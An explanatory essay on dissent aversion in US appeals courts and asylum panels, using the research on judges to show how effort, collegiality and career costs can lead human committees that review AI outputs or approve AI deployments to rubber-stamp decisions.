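# How the costs of dissent shape committees that review AI decisions

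## What disagreement costs, and which panels review AI

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often have a group of people review it. The group may check individual outputs, such as a draft letter or a proposed match between two faces, or decide whether a whole system goes into use. The review works only if members object when they see something wrong. Research on courts where panels of judges decide appeals suggests that panel members do not always object. A judge who disagrees with colleagues sometimes votes with them anyway, because the costs of a dissent (a recorded vote or opinion against the panel's decision) outweigh its benefits. Legal scholars call this dissent aversion. The same kinds of cost arise on committees that review AI.

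In an invented but ordinary case, a housing office uses an AI system to draft decisions on who gets priority for a council flat, and one draft refuses a family with a disabled child. A housing officer, a lawyer and a caseworker on a six-month contract vote on the draft, which needs two votes to pass. Approving it takes each of them about a minute. If the refusal later proves wrong, they may get some of the blame, but it will come months later and they will share it.

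Rejecting the draft is harder than approving it, and the reviewers feel the difference at once. The housing officer would need about forty minutes to read the file and write down which rule the draft gets wrong. The lawyer knows the rules and could write the objection in five minutes, but her two colleagues, whom she sits with every week, would then have to answer it with thirty drafts still waiting. The caseworker would need the forty minutes and would also annoy the other two, and the manager who decides on contract renewals has been praising the new system. None of the three gains anything personally if the family gets its flat, so they may all think the draft is wrong and still approve it unanimously.

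### Effort, goodwill and careers

The forty minutes are an effort cost, meaning the time and work a member must spend to find grounds for disagreement and write them down. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011) built a formal model of judges' behaviour in which this cost plays a large part. Judges have to write the majority opinions that the court assigns them, but the court doesn't assign dissents, so on their account a judge writes one only when the expected benefit offsets the work.

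The lawyer's worry is a collegiality cost, the goodwill a dissenter loses with colleagues who must answer the dissent and will work with the dissenter again. Epstein and colleagues describe a three-judge panel on which the judge who writes the majority opinion revises it to meet the dissenter's points, resents the trouble, and may be harder to win over in a later case. In *Judicial Independence, Collegiality, and the Problem of Dissent in Multi-Member Courts*, Bernice Donald (2019), a federal appeals judge, is concerned with a judge's credibility with the rest of the court, which she says frequent dissents wear down. She recalls her mixed feelings when a young lawyer at a convention heard her name and recognised her as "the dissenting judge".

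Career cost is the risk that a dissenter loses pay, promotion, access or the job. The judges in this research hold office for life, so much of the best evidence on dissent comes from people who can't be fired for it. Most people who review AI outputs have no such protection. In their *Amended Complaint* (2024), the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length projected by an algorithm called nH Predict, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, UnitedHealth calls the claims unfounded and says that only medical directors make coverage decisions. The allegation was still unproven in March 2026, when the two sides were disputing access to evidence and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued its *Order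 on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

A member deciding how to vote compares two answers. The quantity to watch is therefore the asymmetric cost, meaning what the member pays for disagreeing minus what the same member pays for agreeing. The total can mislead. For the housing officer a yes takes one minute and a no takes forty, a gap of thirty-nine. Suppose the office made reviewers give written reasons for approvals as well, so that a yes took twenty-five minutes. Reviewing would then take longer overall, yet the gap would shrink to fifteen minutes, and an officer with moderate doubts would have less reason to swallow them. In symbols, a member votes no when

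B > c(no) − c(yes),

where B is whatever the member expects to gain from objecting, including the satisfaction of having done the job properly. Adding the same amount to both costs leaves the inequality as it was (though a reviewer with too much to write may start to skimp on the reading).

Software can make disagreeing take more effort than agreeing. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, a set of fixed rules without machine learning, to recommend people for enforcement steps such as removal from the country. One caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation, with no panel or colleague to annoy, so the extra effort is almost the only deterrent to rejecting one. The details come from *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International. Caseworkers must give a reason for rejecting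 a recommendation but not for accepting one, and after a rejection they must also update other case systems. In the part of the tool that prepares removals, they have twenty days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance.

Privacy International argues that these features encourage rubber-stamping. The Home Office says in its training material that the reasons staff give for rejecting recommendations help it find faults in the rules and the data. It also told the UK data regulator, the ICO, that it sets no targets for acceptances and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. An internal evaluation, which Privacy International cites, found that staff accepted recommendations more often than under the previous system. Either better recommendations or tired caseworkers could explain the increase. The evaluation also found that staff who rejected a recommendation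 chose the catch-all reason, "not listed", disproportionately often. They seem to have been keeping the effort of rejecting to a minimum, although a badly designed list of reasons would have the same result.

### Silence and persuasion

Minutes and vote counts give only a lower limit on how much members disagreed, because a member can disagree in private and leave no record. Sometimes a member listens to the others and changes her mind, which is honest persuasion and one of the purposes of meeting. But she may also keep her original view and stay quiet, which is suppressed disagreement. The vote is unanimous in both cases. When disagreement is suppressed, though, three votes may represent the views of only one or two people, and anyone who relies on the count will trust the decision too much.

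Judges disagree about whether panel members more often persuade each other or give way to avoid a dissent. In *The Effects of Collegiality on Judicial Decision Making* (2003), Harry Edwards rejects the older idea that judges who differ are worn down into agreement, and credits collegiality instead. Posner has argued that judges do not deliberate together very much. *In Pursuit of Quality* (McCloud 2025) reviews the research on panel effects, which are changes in a member's vote that depend on who else sits on the panel, and finds the same split among scholars. In one study it covers, male judges were 12% to 14% more likely to side with the plaintiff in a sex discrimination case when a woman sat with them. She may have pointed out something the men had missed. But Epstein and colleagues suggest that on politically mixed panels, two judges who care less about the outcome can give way to one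 who cares a great deal, to avoid the trouble of a dissent. That explanation would fit this study too.

Justices of the US Supreme Court vote in private conference and can change sides before the court publishes its opinion, so their votes can be compared at two points. Forrest Maltzman and Paul Wahlbeck, whose figures Epstein and colleagues report, found that at least one justice switched in 36.6% of cases in the 1969 to 1985 terms. Those who switched generally moved to the majority. Justice Byron White, for example, joined the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he began in the minority, and joined the dissenters in 3.3% of those where he began in the majority.

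Dissent aversion would produce that lopsided pattern, but so would persuasion. A justice whose colleagues mostly disagree with him has some reason to think he is mistaken, and most of the arguments he hears will come from the other side. To separate the two explanations, researchers can look for situations where the burden of dissenting changes but the quality of the arguments doesn't, as when a court's caseload grows. Or a committee can collect each member's view before the members hear one another, and compare it with the final vote.

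Donald concludes that judges must sometimes vote against their own "legal conscience", which disturbs her. She also considers a more charitable reading, in which the cost of dissent works as a filter and judges save their dissents for the cases they are surest about. This filter is useful where weak objections are common, but it also holds back objections from people who have more to lose by raising them. In the housing office, the caseworker on the short contract would keep quiet about a fault that the lawyer would raise.

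### Why organisations pay for three reviewers

Three reviewers cost more than one, and the reason to pay for them is the hope that one will catch what another misses. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet expressed this reasoning as a theorem about juries. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong, and members make their mistakes independently, then adding members makes the majority more likely to be right. McCloud also cites Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest at a fair in Plymouth, where some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their pooled estimate was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds off. The benefit depends on independent judgement, which means that each person forms and records a view before learning the others' views.

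Suppose three reviewers each catch a bad output 80% of the time, independently of one another. All three catch it with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and exactly two catch it with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 38.4%. A majority vote therefore catches 89.6% of bad outputs. If the second and third reviewers instead copy the first, the organisation still pays three people and collects three signatures, but the panel catches only 80%, the same as the first reviewer alone.

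The panel's accuracy also depends on its escalation rule, which sets how many objections send a case to further review. If one is enough, a bad output gets through only when all three reviewers miss it, with probability 0.2³, so the panel catches 99.2% of bad outputs. But this rule also flags more good outputs. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of them, the panel wrongly flags 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, compared with 2.8% under majority rule, where at least two reviewers have to make the same mistake.

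| Panel | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% |
| Three, two of whom copy the first | 80% | 10% |
| Three independent, majority decides | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| Three independent, one objection escalates | 99.2% | 27.1% |

Whether the rule in the last row is worth using depends on how rare bad outputs are and how much harm they do. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, majority rule catches about 45 of them and stops 27 good ones. The one-objection rule catches nearly all 50 but stops about 257 good ones, so the organisation checks some 230 more good outputs to find five more bad ones. Whoever does that checking is likely to resent it, so giving a single objection more force can also raise the collegiality cost of making one. The percentages overstate how well real panels perform, because a hard output can fool several people at once even when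 nobody copies anyone else.

### Single outputs and whole systems

Output review means checking AI outputs one by one. EU law, for instance, requires two people to verify certain biometric matches. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis, uses a panel of three. Its evaluators are trained workers and subject experts, who compare the agent's work with a human professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs, which publishes the results, describes a majority vote of independent evaluators, so two can overrule the third. Each evaluator writes a justification for either answer, so rejecting the work takes little more effort than accepting it. The evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful checking. The best agent passed on only 2.5% of projects at the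 benchmark's launch in 2025, and evaluators who failed every project without looking at it would have agreed every time.

Deployment sign-off is the formal approval a system needs before it can go into use. One decision covers everything the system will do, and the people who make it tend to be senior and to work from papers that others have prepared. Some AI companies have committees that sign off new models. The US Department of Defense has one for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. US policy does not ban such weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the department's 2023 directive, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires senior approval for certain systems before formal development and again before fielding. A substantially modified system needs new approval. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of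 the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. All three officials at each stage must approve, so one refusal is enough to hold a system back, unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the review for urgent military need. These arrangements may change, because a 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, as Just Security reported in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

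Nobody can outvote an official who refuses, but colleagues will know who stopped the programme. Dissent also takes effort. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that a working group prepares the papers senior reviewers use to make their decision. A reviewer with doubts has to find grounds for them in those papers or ask for new work.

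## Caseload, colleagues and dissent in United States appeals courts

Most measurements of the costs of dissent come from the United States courts of appeals, which sit between the federal trial courts and the Supreme Court. The twelve regional courts, called circuits, each have their own judges. The court assigns three judges to each appeal more or less at random, so each judge sits with many combinations of colleagues. Court size and caseload differ between circuits and change over the years. Epstein and colleagues used this variation to test whether judges dissent less when the costs of dissent are higher.

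### Willingness to dissent

The main quantity in their model is willingness to dissent, d, the share of a judge's disagreements with the majority that end in a recorded dissent. A judge with d = 1 dissents every time she disagrees, and a judge with d = 0 never does. The authors write

d = f(N, X/N, z),

where N is the number of judges on the court, X/N is the number of cases per judge, and z stands for everything else. They expect d to rise with N, because on a large court any two judges sit together less often and have less reason to protect the relationship. They expect d to fall as cases per judge rise, because a dissent then takes time from a longer queue and colleagues resent having to answer it. A busy court is also less inclined to reconsider its precedents, so a dissent has less chance of changing the law. A link between caseload and dissent could therefore come from higher costs,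 lower benefits or both.

Panel size matters too. Suppose that each of n judges votes for the party bringing the appeal with the same probability p, independently of the others. All of them vote for that party with probability p^n and all vote against it with probability (1 − p)^n. In the remaining cases somebody disagrees, and a share d of those disagreements becomes a dissent. The probability of at least one dissent is

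P = d[1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n].

With p = 0.7 and d = 0.25, a panel of three has a dissent in 15.8% of cases and a panel of nine in 24%.

Epstein and colleagues use this formula to compare the appeals courts with the Supreme Court, where nine justices hear each case. About 62% of Supreme Court cases have a dissent, compared with about 8% of published appeals decisions. In their worked examples, going from three judges to nine multiplies the dissent rate by at most about 2.3, so they attribute much of the remaining gap to stronger dissent aversion in the appeals courts.

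That inference is weaker than it looks, because harder cases and more potential dissenters could produce the gap even if the judges on both courts were equally willing to dissent. For nine judges, the formula treats the minority as making a single decision about whether to dissent. If each justice in the minority instead decides separately, with d = 0.25, and the cases are hard enough for p to be 0.5, at least one justice would dissent in about 60% of cases. A three-judge panel with the same d, hearing easier cases with p = 0.9, would have a dissent in 6.8%. Both figures are close to the real ones.

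The paper's worked example of a 12-judge court assumes instead that judges differ by party. Republican presidents appointed five judges and Democratic presidents appointed seven. The Republican appointees favour the conservative outcome in 70% of cases and the Democratic appointees in 30%, and the gap, 40%, is used as the share of cases in which the two groups disagree. A judge dissents only when outnumbered by two appointees of the other party, and then only in a quarter of disagreements.

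A Republican appointee sits with two Democratic appointees in 7/11 × 6/10, or 38%, of his cases. He disagrees with them in 40% of those cases and dissents in a quarter of the disagreements, so he dissents in 10% of those cases and 3.8% of all his cases. A Democratic appointee sits with two Republican appointees in 18% of cases and dissents in 1.8% of all cases. The average dissent rate for the twelve judges is 2.6%. Since three judges vote in each case, 7.8% of cases have a dissent.

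The 0.25 in this example is an assumption. The dissent rate would be the same if the two groups disagreed in only 10% of cases and an outnumbered judge always dissented. A low dissent rate can therefore mean that judges hide their disagreements or that they have few. Distinguishing between the two requires other methods, which researchers have tried on asylum panels. The example also simplifies who dissents by assuming that single-party panels never have a dissent. In the paper's sample of published decisions, these panels had a dissent in 6.5% of cases, compared with 8.6% for mixed panels, and the difference was not statistically significant.

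Dissent aversion also makes voting records misleading. On a hypothetical court with ten Republican appointees and two Democratic ones, and the same d of 0.25, a Democratic appointee sits with two Republican appointees in 82% of her cases. She votes with them in three-quarters of the cases where she disagrees, so on those panels she votes for the conservative outcome 60% of the time. Across all her cases she votes for that outcome about 55% of the time, although she favours it in only 30%.

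### What a dissent costs and what it brings

Nobody records lost goodwill, so Epstein and colleagues measured the extra work a dissent makes for the majority by the length of its opinion. In 1,025 published appeals decisions from 1989 to 1991, majority opinions averaged 4,733 words when somebody dissented and 3,354 when nobody did, an increase of 41%. (The paper's introduction puts the increase at about 20%, which doesn't match its tables.) After the researchers controlled for the circuit, its caseload, the type of case and whether the panel reversed the trial court, majority opinions were still about 1,380 words longer when there was a dissent.

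Some of those words probably reflect the difficulty of the case, since hard cases take longer to explain and also divide judges. The Supreme Court analysis used later citations to allow for a case's importance. In argued cases, a single dissenting opinion was associated with about 1,000 extra words in the majority opinion when the majority mentioned the dissent. When the majority didn't mention it, the increase was 277 words, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the extra writing seems to come from majorities that decide to reply.

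The rewards of dissenting look small. Later decisions in the same circuit cited a dissent 0.14 times on average, compared with 13.2 times for the majority opinions in the same cases. They never cited 72 of the 80 dissents. Eighty is a small number to generalise from, and Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013), in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, drew on another 422 dissents from a second database.

Citations may also understate what a judge gains from being willing to dissent. If the threat of a dissent persuades the majority to soften its opinion, or one of its members to switch sides, there is no dissent to cite. The dissents that judges publish are then the ones they threatened without success, often because they couldn't show that the majority had made a mistake. Epstein and colleagues give this as one reason why courts cite dissents so rarely.

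A dissent can also attract the attention of the Supreme Court, which chooses most of its cases from petitions by the losing parties. In its 1986 to 1993 terms, the Court agreed to hear 1.7% of petitions from appeals court cases without a dissent and 9.0% of those from cases with one. This comparison doesn't account for other things that attract the justices, such as a conflict between circuits on the same question, so the effect of the dissent itself could be smaller or larger than the difference between these rates.

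### Caseload and court size

Epstein and colleagues compared the twelve circuits year by year from 1990 to 2006. Having 10% more cases per judge was associated with about 7% fewer dissents, and having 10% more judges was associated with about 6.5% more dissents. Circuits whose judges were further apart politically also had more dissents. The average dissent rate was 2.8%, compared with 8% for published decisions, because the count includes unpublished decisions, in which judges rarely record a dissent.

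The dissent rate fell from about 3.4% in 1990–1992 to 2.4% in 2005–2007, while the number of cases per active judge rose from 155 to 205. The authors call this consistent with their theory, but by their own estimate, such an increase in caseload would cut dissents by about 18%. The actual fall was about 29%, so something besides caseload probably contributed.

These results are correlations, and circuits differ in more than size and workload. *Circuit Personalities*, a study based partly on interviews with eighteen appeals judges, describes different traditions of oral argument, publishing opinions and socialising. One or two unusual judges can also move a circuit's average. *Judge Ginsburg on High Number of Dissents on the D.C. Circuit* (Blackman, 2013) quotes a review by Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who was surprised that his own court, which he thought of as very collegial, had the second-highest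 dissent rate of the twelve circuits, 4.6%. He found that two judges had filed 20% of the dissents. Without them, the rate would have been 3.7%, the fourth highest.

Ginsburg's court also had a light caseload, about 67 cases per judge in 1990 against an average of 130, so the caseload theory would predict a high rate of dissent. Ginsburg also gives some direct evidence of dissent aversion. He writes that occasionally a judge on his court says he isn't convinced his colleagues are right but won't dissent, because the issue doesn't matter enough to the development of the law.

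The division of the Fifth Circuit in the early 1980s seemed to offer a better test of court size. The court had 25 judges before the division and 13 afterwards, while the new Eleventh Circuit had 12. If judges dissent less when they expect to sit together more often, dissents should have fallen in both courts. The dissent rate did fall, from 3.6% in the old Fifth Circuit (1971 to 1982) to an average of 1.7% in each of the two courts afterwards.

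But ten of the 25 judges had joined only in 1980. For most of the earlier period the court had about 15 judges, only slightly more than the 13 it had later. Caseloads, however, had risen a great deal. When Epstein and colleagues analysed both factors together, an extra 100 cases per judge was associated with a dissent rate about two percentage points lower, and the number of judges had no significant effect.

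This weakens the collegiality explanation, since the remaining evidence on court size comes from comparing circuits that differ in many other ways. The Supreme Court also fits the explanation poorly. Its nine members sit together in every case, so they should have strong reason to avoid offending one another, yet they dissent far more often than appeals judges. The authors reply that justices have few cases and can easily answer a dissent. That may be right, but it again makes workload the important factor.

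### Natural experiments on workload

When a court gets busier, the kind of case it hears often changes, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of workload need a sudden increase from an unrelated source. Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found one in immigration law. In 2002 the Justice Department began to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases by letting single officials decide most appeals, often without giving reasons. Many of those who lost went straight to the courts of appeals, mostly to the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth, on the West Coast. Caseloads in those two courts jumped by more than 40%, while the others saw much less of the surge.

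Huang set the immigration cases aside and looked at ordinary civil appeals, whose number and type did not change suddenly. The two flooded courts began to reverse trial judges less often, while reversal rates in the other circuits stayed about the same.

An earlier staffing crisis in the Second Circuit provided another check. Between 1996 and 1998, five of its thirteen seats became vacant, and reversals fell. They rose again after the Senate filled four of the seats in 1998. Politics can't easily explain both changes, because four of the five departing judges were Republican appointees and all the new ones were Democratic appointees, so the court shifted toward Democratic appointees both times.

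A reversal differs from a dissent because the panel as a whole disagrees with the trial judge, but reversing may take more work than affirming, much as dissenting takes more work than joining the majority. Judge Ruggero Aldisert, whom Huang cites, warned that judges affirm some cases because a reversal needs "a time-consuming, researched opinion". But Huang's data don't identify individual judges, so the change could also have come from law clerks, staff lawyers or new office procedures.

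Lavie (2016), in *Appellate Courts and Caseload Pressure*, studied the same surge and included dissents. Judges in the Ninth Circuit dissented less, while the Second Circuit reversed less and took longer to decide. This is the closest thing to a causal test of how workload affects dissent, though the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog describes the fall in dissents as slight.

Jon Newman, a senior judge on the Second Circuit, objected to the claim that his court's decisions had got worse. In Newman (2017), *Response to an Unwarranted Accusation*, he reports that filings rose by 66% between 2001 and 2005 but that the number of cases panels considered rose by only 16%. He also disputes that reversing takes longer than affirming, because a panel can reverse on a single point but must answer every major argument of the losing side to affirm. He lists reversals of a few pages alongside affirmances of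 29. Newman thinks a small change in the mix of cases could explain the fall in reversals of 1.3 percentage points that Lavie measured in the Second Circuit.

Newman was defending his own court, but he counted the cases by hand from its calendars, and his figures are also relevant to research on dissent. If caseload per judge rises by 16%, the estimate from the twelve circuits implies about 10% fewer dissents. A court with a dissent rate of 2.8% would drop to about 2.5%, which would be hard to detect in a few years of data. Newman's point about writing time doesn't apply to dissents, because a dissent is always an extra opinion that nobody has to write.

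Later work hasn't settled the size of the effect. Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, studied the opposite change, in which legislatures add judges to a court. The data cover more than 700,000 opinions from 24 state appeals courts between 1970 and 2024. Each added judge was associated with a reversal rate 0.5 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.31 points lower to 1.31 points higher, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a sizeable one. Only four courts gained enough judges at once for the change to count as a large expansion. Howell also reproduced Huang's result with Huang's data, but could not reproduce it with opinions from CourtListener, a public database.

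The only direct causal evidence that workload reduces dissent is therefore a slight fall in dissents in one circuit. That agrees in direction with the comparison of the twelve circuits, but a court that cut its caseload by 10% couldn't count on 7% more dissents.

Judges' willingness to dissent also changes for reasons unrelated to workload. Berdejó and Chen found that appeals judges dissent more as a presidential election approaches, with a peak about three months before it. In these periods, they also cite procedural reasons for dissenting twice as often. Larsen and Devins (2026), in *Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals*, report that separate opinions, which include dissents, are becoming more common in the appeals courts, probably in part because of political polarisation. Some judges seem to write them for a national audience, perhaps with a Supreme Court vacancy in mind, and may find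 a dissent worth the effort even if no court ever cites it.

### Judges who share a courthouse

Court size is a crude measure of how well judges know one another. In *The Elevator Effect* (2023), the political scientists Morgan Hazelton, Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson used a more direct one, comparing pairs of judges who work in the same building with pairs who work in different cities. Appeals judges travel to hear cases together but spend most of their time in their own offices, which are scattered across the circuit. Those who share a building also meet in its lifts and car park.

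ABA Journal's *How collegiality can influence judicial decisions* reports the results of a study based mainly on published appeals decisions about police searches and seizures from 1953 to 2010. Liberal and conservative positions on this subject are fairly easy to tell apart. The researchers also interviewed seven appeals judges, four former appeals court clerks and five former Supreme Court clerks. Overall, judges wrote separate opinions equally often whether or not they shared a courthouse with the judge who wrote the majority opinion. But when the two differed politically, they were less likely to disagree publicly if they worked in the same building.

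Time spent together had a similar effect. An appeals judge who had served with the majority's author for as long as anyone in the data was three percentage points less likely to dissent than one who had just met the author. The dissent rate in these cases was a little over 7%, so the difference is almost half of it. In the Supreme Court the difference was five points on a rate of 21%. (That rate presumably counts each justice's vote separately, since most of the Court's cases have at least one dissent.)

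Dissents between Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg followed the same trend. In their first two years together, he dissented from 47% of her majority opinions and she from 40% of his. In their last two years, the figures were 19% and 27%. The cases also changed over that decade, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

These findings may mean that contact suppresses dissent, because a judge has more to lose by attacking the opinion of a colleague she will soon see again. They may instead mean that judges who know each other listen better and so come to agree more often. Nelson favours the second reading in Penn Stater's *Judicial Rhetoric*, saying that judges who get to know one another are more inclined to listen to each other's arguments. Edwards has likewise objected that statistical studies of judges' politics miss the moderating effect of discussion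 among colleagues.

Two results favour the listening account. If contact simply made dissent harder, judges who share a courthouse should dissent less whatever their politics, but the overall rate of dissent didn't change. Politically similar judges in the same courthouse must also have disagreed in public slightly more often than those in different courthouses, unless the mix of pairs differed.

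*Appeals Judges Only Rely on Ideology When Reviewing Judges They Don't Know*, a Journal of Politics blog post by the same three authors, summarises their related study of appeals judges reviewing trial judges. When an appeals judge and a trial judge worked in different courthouses, the chance that the appeals judge voted to reverse ranged from under 10% for rulings that suited the appeals judge's politics to as much as 25% for rulings that didn't. When they shared a courthouse, it was about 15% either way. Sharing a courthouse made appeals judges less likely to reverse rulings they disliked and more likely to reverse rulings they liked. Fear of offending a colleague would explain only the first change. The authors think appeals judges learn how careful a particular trial judge is and rely on that instead of politics.

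Other findings are easier to explain by suppression. According to ABA Journal, judges were also affected by how long they expected to go on serving together. Expected future contact gives a judge a reason to avoid a quarrel but, unlike past contact, can't yet have taught the judge whom to trust. Judges who expected more years with the majority's author were noticeably less willing to end an opinion with a blunt "I dissent", which lawyers consider rude. Judges dissenting from a political opponent in the same building used an estimated 8.3 fewer negative emotional words. Persuasion on the law wouldn't explain why judges who still dissented were more polite. Some judges are evidently protecting a relationship, even if others have changed their minds.

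Hinkle, Nelson and Hazelton (2022), in *Deferring, Deliberating, or Dodging Review*, add a third possibility besides giving way and being persuaded, which is that a majority may change its decision to keep a higher court from reviewing it.

### When a higher court acts on a dissent

That third possibility depends on somebody above the panel reading the dissent. In the appeals courts this can be the full circuit, whose active judges can vote to rehear a case that a panel has decided. This rehearing, called en banc review, takes a lot of judges' time and happens in only about 1% of cases. The judges can't study every panel decision in detail, so they need some way to spot the ones worth rehearing.

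Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec (2016), in *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, model a dissent as a warning to the full court. When a panel whose majority is more liberal than the full court reaches a conservative result, the full court would have done the same and has no reason to look further. When the panel reaches a liberal result, the full court might agree or disagree, and it can be sure only by rehearing the case. The third judge on the panel knows the facts, but writing a dissent takes effort. In the model, she therefore dissents only when the panel has departed far enough from what the full court wants to make a rehearing worth hoping for. As a result, the full court can learn from whether she dissents.

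A full circuit learns more from a dissent when the dissenting judge usually agrees with the majority, because something is then more likely to be wrong with the decision. A judge whose politics are far from the majority's may dissent over minor disagreements, so colleagues discount her warning. Beim and colleagues tested this on decisions from 1986 to 2002, using every case that a full circuit had voted to rehear and a random sample of the rest. The chance of a rehearing was 3% when the dissenting judge was politically very distant from the majority and 17% when she was very close to it.

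The full court's own politics mattered even more. A dissent raised the chance of a rehearing by about three percentage points if the full court was politically close to the panel, and by about 46 points if it was far away. A full court that reheard a case was also more likely to overturn the panel if there had been a dissent.

These figures affect B in the inequality for a member's vote, B > c(no) − c(yes). Part of B is the value the dissenter places on a second look at the case, multiplied by how much the dissent raises the chance of getting one. A judge who values a rehearing equally in both settings gains about fifteen times as much from a dissent that adds 46 percentage points as from one that adds three, for the same effort of writing it. A court can therefore make dissent more worthwhile without making it easier, provided that someone with the power to reopen the case notices the dissent.

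Cases with dissents are often more difficult or important, so a full court might have reheard some of them even without the dissent. Researchers also disagree about whether judges dissent strategically. A study by Virginia Hettinger, Stefanie Lindquist and Wendy Martinek found no evidence that they do, although Beim and colleagues cite several other studies that found some.

Ginsburg's court provides a rough test of whether judges dissent less when rehearings become rare. Blackman quotes him as saying that the full court reheard about six cases a year in the 1980s, three in the 1990s and fewer than one in the following decade, a decline he attributes partly to growing trust among the judges. The dissent rate also fell, from 5.5% in 1990–1997 to 3.6% in 1998–2007, but the earlier figure would have been 3.9% without the two frequent dissenters. The other judges dissented almost as often as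 before, even though a dissent had become much less likely to lead to a rehearing.

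## Asylum panels and the disagreement that unanimous rulings conceal

In *Decision-Making Under a Norm of Consensus*, Joshua Fischman (2007) compared how the same judges voted with different colleagues to estimate how often members of a unanimous panel had disagreed at the start. Suppose a judge votes for asylum in 40% of her cases when she sits with generous colleagues and in 10% when she sits with strict ones. If a computer assigns the cases at random, the two sets are equally strong on average, so the difference must come from her colleagues.

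Asylum appeals suit the method. The claimant must show a well-founded fear of persecution on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and that standard is loose enough for judges to disagree about. Judges can also rarely compromise on the outcome, because the claimant either wins asylum or faces deportation.

### Two prices for one dissent

In Fischman's model, every judge has a position on a line from strict to generous. Each case has a cutoff on the same line, low for a strong claim and high for a weak one. A judge wants to grant asylum if her position is above the cutoff, and the further she is from it, the more she minds voting against her own view. If one judge dissents, she incurs a cost c_d and the two judges in the majority each incur a cost c_m, which Fischman assumes is no larger than c_d.

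Dissenting takes effort and loses a judge some goodwill and credibility. The majority has to answer the dissent and faces a greater risk that a higher court will overturn the decision. Fischman supports the point about reversal with a 1998 article by Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller on whistleblowing in the appeals courts.

A judge in the minority would rather dissent than give way only if her distance from the cutoff exceeds c_d. The two judges in the majority would both rather give way than face a dissent if their distances are less than c_m. In the model, the judges vote one after another in random order, each anticipating how later judges will respond. The table applies these rules to six invented panels, using the costs Fischman estimated for asylum cases, c_d = 1.71 and c_m = 1.36.

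| Minority judge's distance from the cutoff | Majority judges' distances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 and 2.0 | Unanimous, the minority judge gives way |
| 2.0 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Unanimous, the majority gives way |
| 2.0 | 1.5 and 2.0 | Dissent |
| 1.0 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Unanimous, whoever votes first decides |
| 2.0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | Half the time the majority gives way, otherwise a dissent |
| 1.0 | 0.5 and 1.5 | Unanimous, the minority judge prevails one time in six |

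In the second row, two judges could outvote the third but don't, because she feels strongly enough to dissent and neither of them cares enough about the case to put up with a dissent. In the fourth row, all three would rather agree than win, so the minority judge prevails if she votes first. In the fifth, one majority judge wants to give way and the other would rather hold out, but neither wants to break with the other, so the result depends on which of them votes first.

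If both costs were zero, colleagues would have no effect on a judge's vote. If only the majority's cost, c_m, were zero, a minority judge might still keep quiet, but the majority would never give way and would decide every case. The majority's cost therefore determines whether dissent aversion changes decisions or only hides disagreement with them.

### What the Ninth Circuit's votes imply

Fischman applied the model to 1,892 asylum cases that the Ninth Circuit decided between 1992 and 2000. The court granted asylum in 18% of them and was unanimous in 95%. It left 92% of the decisions unpublished, so later cases could not cite them as precedent.

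A judge's leaning varies somewhat from case to case, and the model measures distance in standard deviations of that variation. On this scale, the median Republican and Democratic appointees were 0.85 apart. An outvoted judge would accept a result up to 1.71 away from her own view, about twice that gap, before writing a dissent. Judges in the majority would accept a result up to 1.36 away from their own views to avoid a dissent.

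Fischman then simulated the judges' likely initial views from the votes they cast. They agreed from the start in about 49% of cases. In 32.5% one judge gave way to the other two, in 13.3% two judges gave way to one, and in the remaining 5.3% one judge dissented. On these estimates, judges initially disagreed almost ten times as often as one of them dissented. When one side gave way, the minority prevailed 29% of the time, which Fischman describes as roughly one-third.

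Excluding cases in which the majority gave way, an outvoted judge dissented in 5.3 of every 37.8 disagreements, so willingness to dissent was 14%.

Individual judges' voting records look more moderate than the judges were. Judge Reinhardt voted for asylum in 62% of his cases, but Fischman estimates that he favoured it in 92%. Judge Wallace voted for it in 4% of his cases, and Fischman estimates that he favoured it in 1%. Colleagues pulled both judges' votes towards the middle.

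Nobody recorded what the judges thought before they conferred, so the 49% depends on the model being right. Even if it is, the standard error of 5.8 percentage points gives a range of about 38% to 60%. The estimates of the two costs and the rate of initial agreement come from the 2007 working paper. *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges* (Fischman, 2011), the journal article that followed, reports that the model predicts votes better than one in which judges always vote as they prefer. It again puts unanimous decisions at 95% and adds that roughly half of the cases could have gone the other way before a different panel. That share measures how much the choice of judges matters, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the estimate that judges initially disagreed in about half of cases.

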